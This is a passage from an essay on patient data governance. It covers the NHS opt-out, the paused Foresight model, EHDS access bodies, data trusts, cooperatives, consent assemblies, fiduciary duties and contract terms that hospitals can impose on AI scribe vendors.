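In 2021, the NHS announced a plan to collect GP records for planning and research, and campaigners told people how to refuse. About 107,000 people opted out in May and nearly 1.3 million in June, according to Kelly's *NHS Data Sharing Plans Delayed Again as Millions of Patients Opt-out*. The low numbers before the campaign therefore can't have meant that everyone else was content to share their data.

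medConfidential argues that opt-outs have no material effect on research. That is plausible for most studies. In the earlier example of a complication that affects 10% of patients, suppose that 8% of those patients opted out, compared with 5% of the others. The apparent rate would be 9.7%, much closer to the truth than the 6.9% that resulted when patients had to opt in. Opt-outs could still matter for a rare disease, or where many people in one community refuse.

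Surveys suggest that people are unsure whether they have opted out. Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* reports that 41% of people who were comfortable with the use of their own data said they had opted out. If only about 5% of the population has opted out, that figure can't hold for the whole population unless hardly anyone is comfortable. Many respondents were probably mistaken. In the same survey, people who said they had opted out were more confident than average in the NHS's data protection (64% against 52%), so opting out doesn't always mean distrust.

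The opt-out has the same gap as the European one. The NHS Federated Data Platform, supplied by the American company Palantir, combines information that hospitals use to run their services. In a June 2026 statement on contractors' access to data, the National Data Guardian, England's official adviser on the use of patient data, explained that the opt-out didn't apply to the platform because the NHS was using it only to support care. The National Data Guardian (2026) removed this passage in July as outside the statement's scope. An English patient who opts out to keep technology companies away from her records may therefore be disappointed. The opt-out wouldn't apply to an AI scribe that only writes her notes, for the same reason.

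### The dispute over Foresight

NHS England also runs a secure processing environment for de-identified records, which it calls a secure data environment. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight there, a model that learns from patients' medical histories to predict what will happen to them next. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* describes training on data from 57 million people and the hope that the model will show where early treatment could save lives. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reports that the researchers built Foresight on Llama 2, a language model that Meta had released publicly.

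In June 2025, NHS England paused the project. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said it hadn't known that the model was using GP data collected for Covid-19 research, according to Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). GPs had reason to object because they are legally the controllers of their patients' records. The committee wanted NHS England to refer itself to the data protection regulator (RCGP, 2025).

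The two sides disagreed mainly about purpose. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* links the model to Covid-19 by presenting it as a way to predict health outcomes more effectively after the pandemic. The doctors doubted that permission to study Covid-19 covered a model that could predict almost any illness. Patients face the same problem when vendors change what they use data for. The secure environment controls who can read the records, but it did not solve this problem because somebody still has to decide what those readers may do with them.

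medConfidential (2025) then complained to the regulator that NHS England had been unable to show that it had met its own obligations when deciding to use the data. The group found one line in the public register of data uses for 2020, which did not describe Foresight. If that is correct, an interested patient could have read the whole register without learning that her records would train an AI model.

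In July 2026, more than a year later, NHS England's page still described the project as paused. The pause shows that outsiders can stop a public project when they find out about it. But the doctors found out only after training on the records had begun, and pausing the project doesn't remove anything from the model.

### Who controls the authority

Foresight also shows the risk when the organisation guarding the data wants a project to succeed. NHS England ran the environment and called the project "groundbreaking". The EHDS could create a milder version of this conflict, because access bodies must police data use and are also supposed to make more data available. The regulation requires them to avoid conflicts of interest and separate some functions, for example by having different staff assess applications and prepare the data.

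An access body also has less freedom to refuse than a biobank's access committee. If an application meets the regulation's criteria and any security risks are under control, the access body must approve it. It can't reject an application for a lawful product just because most patients would dislike the product, unless the product conflicts with a national ethical rule. A country can't use such a rule to bring back a general requirement for consent, because the regulation overrides national rules on that point. Access bodies must work with patients' representatives, but patients don't vote on applications.

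Political pressure is harder to guard against. Under the EHDS, nobody should influence an access body's decisions, yet the government sets the body's budget and may place it inside an existing public organisation. In England, the government plans to merge NHS England into the health department, which would bring NHS England's data environment closer to ministers. It also plans a £600 million health data research service, so ministers will have a strong interest in showing results. medConfidential's *Bulletin, 22nd May 2026* (2026) accuses a former health secretary of letting political ambition shape decisions. The group is a committed opponent of these policies, but patients who don't share its view of that minister may still want ministers kept out of decisions about their records.

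Some patients will object to companies getting access at all. The EHDS lets companies apply on much the same terms as universities, and the fees may cover only the cost of supplying the data, so the health system earns nothing from a successful product. The regulation's introduction expresses a hope for products at "affordable and fair prices", but no rule on permits sets a price. Excluding companies would also have a drawback, since universities rarely turn a model into a product that hospitals can buy and maintain.

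Despite these weaknesses, patients gain oversight that hardly exists in a private vendor chain. Access bodies must publish applications, permits and refusals, with their reasons, and report on audits and fines. A patient can complain, ask a non-profit organisation to act for her, and claim compensation if a breach of the rules harms her. The ban on using her data to raise her insurance premiums protects her even if she has never heard of the EHDS. Abridge's government template, by contrast, gives her no right to enforce any of its terms.

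Patients benefit from the opt-out only if they know about it, and from a public register only if they read it. Health services could do more with the NHS App, which about three quarters of people in the Understanding Patient Data survey use. If the app showed patients each project that had used their records, with the opt-out beside it, they could see what they were refusing and would be much less likely to miss projects like Foresight.

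## Trusts, cooperatives and duties that do not depend on consent

A public access body controls only the data that pass through it, so a hospital can still sign a contract that lets its scribe vendor train on recordings. Patients could instead appoint a body of their own to deal with the vendor. Lawmakers and hospitals could also set limits that apply to the vendor regardless of what a patient has signed.

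To compare these arrangements, suppose the vendor's annotation contractor keeps the transcripts it was sent to check and trains its own speech product on them. The patient in the example refused commercial training, but the contractor doesn't know that, and the hospital and the vendor don't know about the product. To protect her, an arrangement needs a way to find out what the contractor is doing and the power to stop it.

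### Data trusts

PHG Foundation's *Data intermediaries for health* (2024) uses "data intermediary" as a loose term for bodies that stand between people and the users of their data. Data trusts have the strictest legal duties of these bodies. In a trust, a trustee holds property or rights for the benefit of others. English courts developed the idea in the 14th century, partly to help crusaders who had signed over their land before leaving and could not get it back under ordinary law.

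*Bottom-up data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes that people pool their legal data rights, such as the rights to see their data, move them and have them erased. A trustee would use these rights for all members, following the trust's founding terms. One trust might favour medical research, while another might keep risk as low as possible. Patients could choose a trust while they were healthy, instead of deciding in an exam room, and switch if they changed their minds.

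The trustee would owe patients undivided loyalty. It would have to put their interests first and could not profit from the trust beyond its fee, whereas an ordinary duty of care requires only reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. If patients sued, the trustee would have to show that it had acted properly.

The trustee would refuse mainly by having data erased. Losing one patient's transcript makes little difference to a vendor, but the vendor would have good reason to negotiate with a trustee who could withdraw 50,000.

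A trustee could also ask questions that few patients ask. Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study in which some large organisations had never received a request from anyone to see their own data, although the right had existed for more than 15 years. Follow-up requests sometimes produced data missing from the first answer. In the example, a European trustee could get the contractor's name from the hospital, ask the contractor what it held, and keep asking. This might expose a careless contractor, but a dishonest one could leave the training dataset out of its answer.

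The law is a more basic obstacle. The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit body to bring complaints for them, but Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that it does not let a trustee take over their rights of access, portability and erasure, and they call for legislation to change this. American patients have even fewer rights to pool, since HIPAA gives them no general right to erasure. *Data protection beyond data rights* (Duncan, 2023) describes such collective bodies as building on individual data rights, so weak individual rights limit what a trustee can do.

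Data trusts have so far been tested mostly in pilots. One English project, the General Practice Data Trust, explored whether a trust might suit patients who had opted out of sharing their GP records.

### Health data cooperatives

A data cooperative belongs to its members. At the Swiss non-profit MIDATA (2019), which researchers from two universities co-founded in 2015, people deposit copies of their health data in encrypted accounts. Outside researchers apply to use the data, and each account holder decides whether to release hers to that project. The cooperative's statutes require explicit, informed consent even for anonymised data, whereas HIPAA does not. MIDATA pays nobody for sharing data, because its founders didn't want to tempt people with money.

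Account holders who live in Switzerland can apply to become members for 40 francs. Each member has one vote at the general assembly, which elects a board and a data ethics council of three to seven people. The council reviews services and research projects, but the board decides what to do with its recommendations. According to Fink (2024), cooperative boards in general owe their members duties that include care and loyalty.

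Account holders can export or delete their data and close their accounts. Members who also want to give up their vote must give three months' notice before the end of a year, and they don't get the 40 francs back. If the cooperative closes, it must invite everyone to take a copy of their data and then delete the data.

By July 2018, 8,100 people, or about one in a thousand people in Switzerland, had registered for a pollen allergy app that stores its data on the platform. They held accounts but did not have to be voting members. Open Future (2022) also names polypoly and Salus.coop among Europe's data cooperatives.

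The cooperative could do very little about the annotation contractor. Its council could recommend rejecting an application for data, and the patient could refuse to release hers, but the contractor never applied because it already had her transcript from the vendor. MIDATA's *My Data* promises that the platform logs each access to data, but the log doesn't cover copies held elsewhere. The cooperative would control the transcript only if the hospital kept it on the platform and required vendors to go through the platform for any use beyond the note.

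A cooperative could also bargain for its members. *The Data Governance Act and the EU's move towards facilitating data sharing* explains that the EU's proposed Act described cooperatives that negotiate terms before members consent. But a hospital would have little reason to negotiate with a cooperative that represented only one in a thousand of its patients.

### Data altruism organisations

The final Data Governance Act also created a label for organisations that collect donated data. *Data altruism and the “consent” question* (Christofidou, Arvanitis and colleagues, 2025) defines data altruism as sharing data voluntarily for purposes of general interest, such as medical research, with no reward beyond compensation for the costs of sharing. Data altruism is not itself a legal basis for using personal data, so the organisation still needs each donor's consent.

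A registered organisation must be non-profit and legally independent of profit-making companies. It must use the data only for the stated purposes, record who used them and why, and give donors an easy way to withdraw consent. The organisation chooses the projects within the limits of donors' consent, and donors don't get a vote. Registration is voluntary. An early registrant, Datalog in Barcelona, collects data on households' energy and water use rather than medical records.

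Christofidou and colleagues see real promise in a common European system for consent to research. The system offers little to the patient who refused, because the contractor got her transcript without going through any organisation in it, so their records would not mention the transcript. It could help a patient who wants to contribute her transcript when her hospital bans training on everyone's, since she could still get a copy and donate it.

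### Consent assemblies

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose that a randomly chosen group decide on behalf of everyone affected. They adapt the idea from citizens' assemblies, which have advised governments on subjects such as abortion in Ireland and climate policy in France. A regulator or company would submit a proposed use of data, and the assembly would work through it as follows:

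1. The organisers invite thousands of people at random and draw a panel from those who accept, balanced by characteristics such as age and gender and perhaps by attitudes to privacy.
2. The panel hears from the company and from independent experts.
3. Members discuss the proposal in small groups and together, with a neutral facilitator.
4. The assembly accepts the use, rejects it or sets conditions, and passes on only recommendations that at least 75% of members support.

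Assemblies would normally consider a purpose, such as training AI models, rather than a single company. If the technology or the law changed, a new panel would reconsider the question. In one imagined case, several websites want to sell their users' photos to an AI start-up. The assembly refuses because people could not have foreseen this use when they agreed to share data with "third parties".

Nobody has set up a consent assembly yet. A large citizens' assembly may take 2,000 person-days, with 100 members meeting for 20 days. A smaller council of 15 members meeting for one or two days takes at most 30 person-days, which a group of hospitals could fund. Even a few such councils would require much less from patients than reading 180 privacy notices, and their members would have time to understand the question.

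Unlike trustees, the panel members would owe other patients no legal duty of loyalty. Kyi and colleagues would let individuals opt out of the panel's decisions, and want regulators and companies to explain why they don't follow any recommendation they reject. An assembly could therefore recommend a ban on the contractor's kind of product, but a regulator or a hospital would have to enforce it. The assembly would also have disbanded long before anyone discovered the product.

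### Capture, low turnout and patients who disagree

Any body that represents patients may start to serve the companies it deals with. MIDATA's statutes, for example, provide for the cooperative to earn money when others use members' data, which gives its board a reason to approve paying projects. Several rules reduce this risk. The cooperative pays no dividends, ethics council members can't sit on the board, and a tenth of the members can call an extraordinary assembly. Electing patients isn't enough if specialists dominate the meetings. *What can data trusts for health research learn from participatory governance* finds that experts still lead many biobanks' access committees, even where patients have seats.

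Random selection makes lobbying harder because a company can't know in advance who will be chosen. But companies would still supply some of the panel's information, and Kyi and colleagues accept that companies may try to manipulate it. They cite research in which assembly members saw through this kind of framing.

Participation is a bigger problem for trusts and cooperatives. Delacroix and Lawrence expect little interest at first and worry that trusts would mainly strengthen people who already understand data. They suggest a publicly funded default trust for everyone who doesn't choose one, much like a default pension, with frequent reminders that they can leave. Patients who never chose to join a trust have hardly authorised its trustee, so a default trust that could only restrict uses of data would be easier to justify than one that could also approve them.

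In a hospital with 100,000 patients, a 75% majority could overrule as many as 25,000. Letting those patients opt out would protect them in theory, but the vendor would then have to find and exclude their transcripts, a difficulty that the collective decision was supposed to avoid. Losing the vote also matters more for patients who objected, because they can't easily get their words back out of a trained model, whereas outvoted patients who wanted to contribute can donate their data another way. It would therefore be fairer to require a large majority for permission and treat anything less as a refusal. If an assembly split 55% to 45%, as the New York patients who heard the longer explanation of the scribe did, that would count as a refusal.

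Kyi and colleagues concede that individuals would lose some control, and that a group decision may not be specific enough to count as consent under the GDPR. They suggest that assemblies could set recommended options for individuals to accept or change. A hospital could act on an assembly's refusal straight away, because it doesn't need consent to leave data unused. MIDATA avoids the loss of control by letting the account holder decide on every release, but she then has to answer every request. These arrangements should be compared with the control a patient in a vendor chain has now, which is often only the choice of whether to have a scribe.

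### Duties on whoever holds the data

All these bodies need patients to join, vote or at least be represented. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has suggested putting duties directly on companies instead. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he compares online companies to doctors and lawyers, who learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against those clients. A company that collects personal data would likewise be an "information fiduciary", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty.

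*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen, rejects the comparison between social media companies and doctors. It argues that a doctor can usually earn a living without betraying patients, but a social media company funded by targeted advertising profits from exploiting its users' data. The company's directors also owe duties to shareholders, who want that profit. Khan and Pozen fear that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as changing the companies' business models. Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must obey the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders.

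Delacroix and Lawrence also reject Balkin's proposal because they think loyalty can't be partial. They compare the companies to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes. A scribe vendor funded by hospital subscriptions has less of a conflict than an advertising company, because it can make money by writing good notes. The conflict begins when the vendor wants to use the same transcripts for another product.

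An older medical case shows how easily such a duty can fail to reach beyond the doctor. John Moore's doctor in Los Angeles used cells from his removed spleen to develop a valuable cell line without telling him. In 1990, California's Supreme Court held that Moore could sue the doctor for hiding his research and financial interests. The companies involved had no such duty to Moore, since they were not his doctors. In later work, Balkin proposes closing this gap by making the duties "run with the data", so that anyone who receives the data must accept them too. The annotation contractor would then be breaking the law by training its product, but the duty alone would not help anyone detect the breach.

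Solove argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that consent to the use of data should usually give a company only a weak permission, with duties attached, because most such consent is neither a real choice nor entirely meaningless. The company would have to ask for consent properly, respect people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them and avoid unreasonable risks. A patient who accepted "product improvement" might reasonably expect a more accurate scribe, but not a tool that helps an insurer reject claims. She would have grounds to complain about that tool even if she had not foreseen it.

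This seems a sensible way to treat the vague forms that hospitals use now. But courts would have to decide what patients reasonably expect, and companies could gradually lower those expectations by announcing more uses. American law needs a further change before the idea can help with AI scribes. Hospitals send recordings to vendors under HIPAA's rules for treatment and operations, which do not require consent, so duties that arise only when a company relies on consent would not cover most of the vendor chain.

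### Banned uses and liability for suppliers

Lawmakers can also forbid a use entirely. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers from using genetic information to set premiums or decide who is eligible, and employers from using it in hiring. These uses remain illegal even if a patient signs a consent form. The ban applies only to the uses the act covers, which don't include life insurance.

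A ban applies equally to every patient, so it doesn't depend on a permission label being preserved through six hand-offs. A ban on a final use is also easier to enforce than a ban on training. A regulator can examine how an insurer sets its premiums without tracing any transcripts. To enforce a ban on training, it would have to inspect the contractor's systems, and it would first need a reason to suspect the contractor. Bans on final uses would not help the patient in the example, because a speech product is legal and she objects to being part of it.

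Making a hospital or vendor liable for a supplier's misuse of patient data can give it a reason to check on the supplier, and the patient doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a controller or processor that shares responsibility for harmful, unlawful processing may have to compensate the person in full, and can then recover the others' shares from them. HIPAA lets the government penalise a hospital for violations by a business associate acting as its agent, but doesn't let the patient sue.

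The vendor should bear most of the cost of a contractor's misconduct because it chose the contractor and can inspect it, whereas the hospital may have had no way to see the misconduct. The law firm Morgan Lewis advises hospitals to specify in contracts who pays for the improper use or disclosure of patient data, and to require vendors to carry insurance. Insurance matters because a small vendor's promise to pay is worth little if a large claim would bankrupt it. Liability also works poorly if patients must prove a financial loss, because most people whose transcripts trained a product will have none. Fixed damages, like those in California's recording law, avoid this problem.

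### What a hospital can put in its contract

A hospital doesn't have to wait for new laws or institutions. It can refuse to buy a scribe unless the vendor accepts better terms, and the first of these would deal with training:

> The vendor will not use recordings, transcripts, notes or anything derived from them, with or without names, to train, test or improve a model unless the hospital approves that use in writing. Even then, it will use only the data of patients who have separately agreed. The vendor will hold its suppliers to the same rule.

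The words "with or without names" close the route through de-identification. Morgan Lewis recommends that hospitals consider restricting training on de-identified data too, as well as on prompts, outputs and usage records. For the patient in the example, the contract would need four further terms:

| Term | What the vendor agrees to | What the hospital can check |
|---|---|---|
| New subcontractors | It gives 30 days' notice and sends no patient data until the hospital approves | The supplier list against the vendor's data transfer logs |
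| Deletion | It and its suppliers delete audio and transcripts within a week of the doctor signing the note | Deletion logs that cover backups, and spot checks |
| Audit | The hospital or an independent auditor may inspect the vendor and any supplier whose staff can read transcripts | Access and export records |
| Derived models | It lists every model trained on the hospital's data, sells none for an unapproved purpose, and withdraws any model trained in breach of the contract | The list of models and datasets, and tests for memorised text |

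The contract should also exempt misuse of patient data from any cap on damages and let patients enforce these terms themselves.

Such terms would let the hospital make the vendor cut off the annotation contractor, pay for the harm and demand the deletion of the speech product. The hospital would have a reasonable chance of discovering the product if its auditors found that the contractor had exported transcripts. It would be better protected if it required annotators to work inside the vendor's system, where they could read transcripts but not download them.

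Another method is to plant a few invented conversations among the real ones, with names and phrases that appear nowhere else. If the contractor's product later reproduced one of them, that would be strong evidence that the contractor had trained on the hospital's transcripts. Failure to reproduce them would not show that the transcripts went unused, because models don't repeat everything they learn from.

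### What hospitals can afford to demand

A hospital has a much better chance of getting the terms it wants if its privacy officer presents them while vendors are still competing. The privacy director Khan describes being asked to review an AI contract days before the tool goes live, when staff have already chosen the product and agreed on the price. The hospital can still reduce the risk at that point, but its choices are "narrower and more expensive".

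Bargaining power also depends on size. A large hospital system can offer a vendor thousands of doctors, while a clinic with four doctors will probably have to accept the standard contract or go without the product. Some vendors may also charge more if they can't train on the data. Smaller hospitals could ask for the terms together, since many American hospitals already buy supplies through group purchasing organisations. A vendor that refuses a purchasing group may lose hundreds of customers instead of one clinic.

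Audits are likely to be the most expensive term. Suppose each annual inspection of a company takes ten working days. A hospital with 20 AI tools and eight sub-processors for each would need 20 × 9 × 10 = 1,800 days a year, or about eight full-time staff. If only two of each vendor's sub-processors have staff who can read transcripts, inspecting just those and the vendors would take 600 days. If 50 hospitals with the same tools shared those inspections, each would contribute 12 days.

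A hospital that can't afford even that should first insist on a complete ban on training, so that the vendor doesn't have to track individual choices, and on quick deletion, which leaves the vendor's suppliers less data to misuse.
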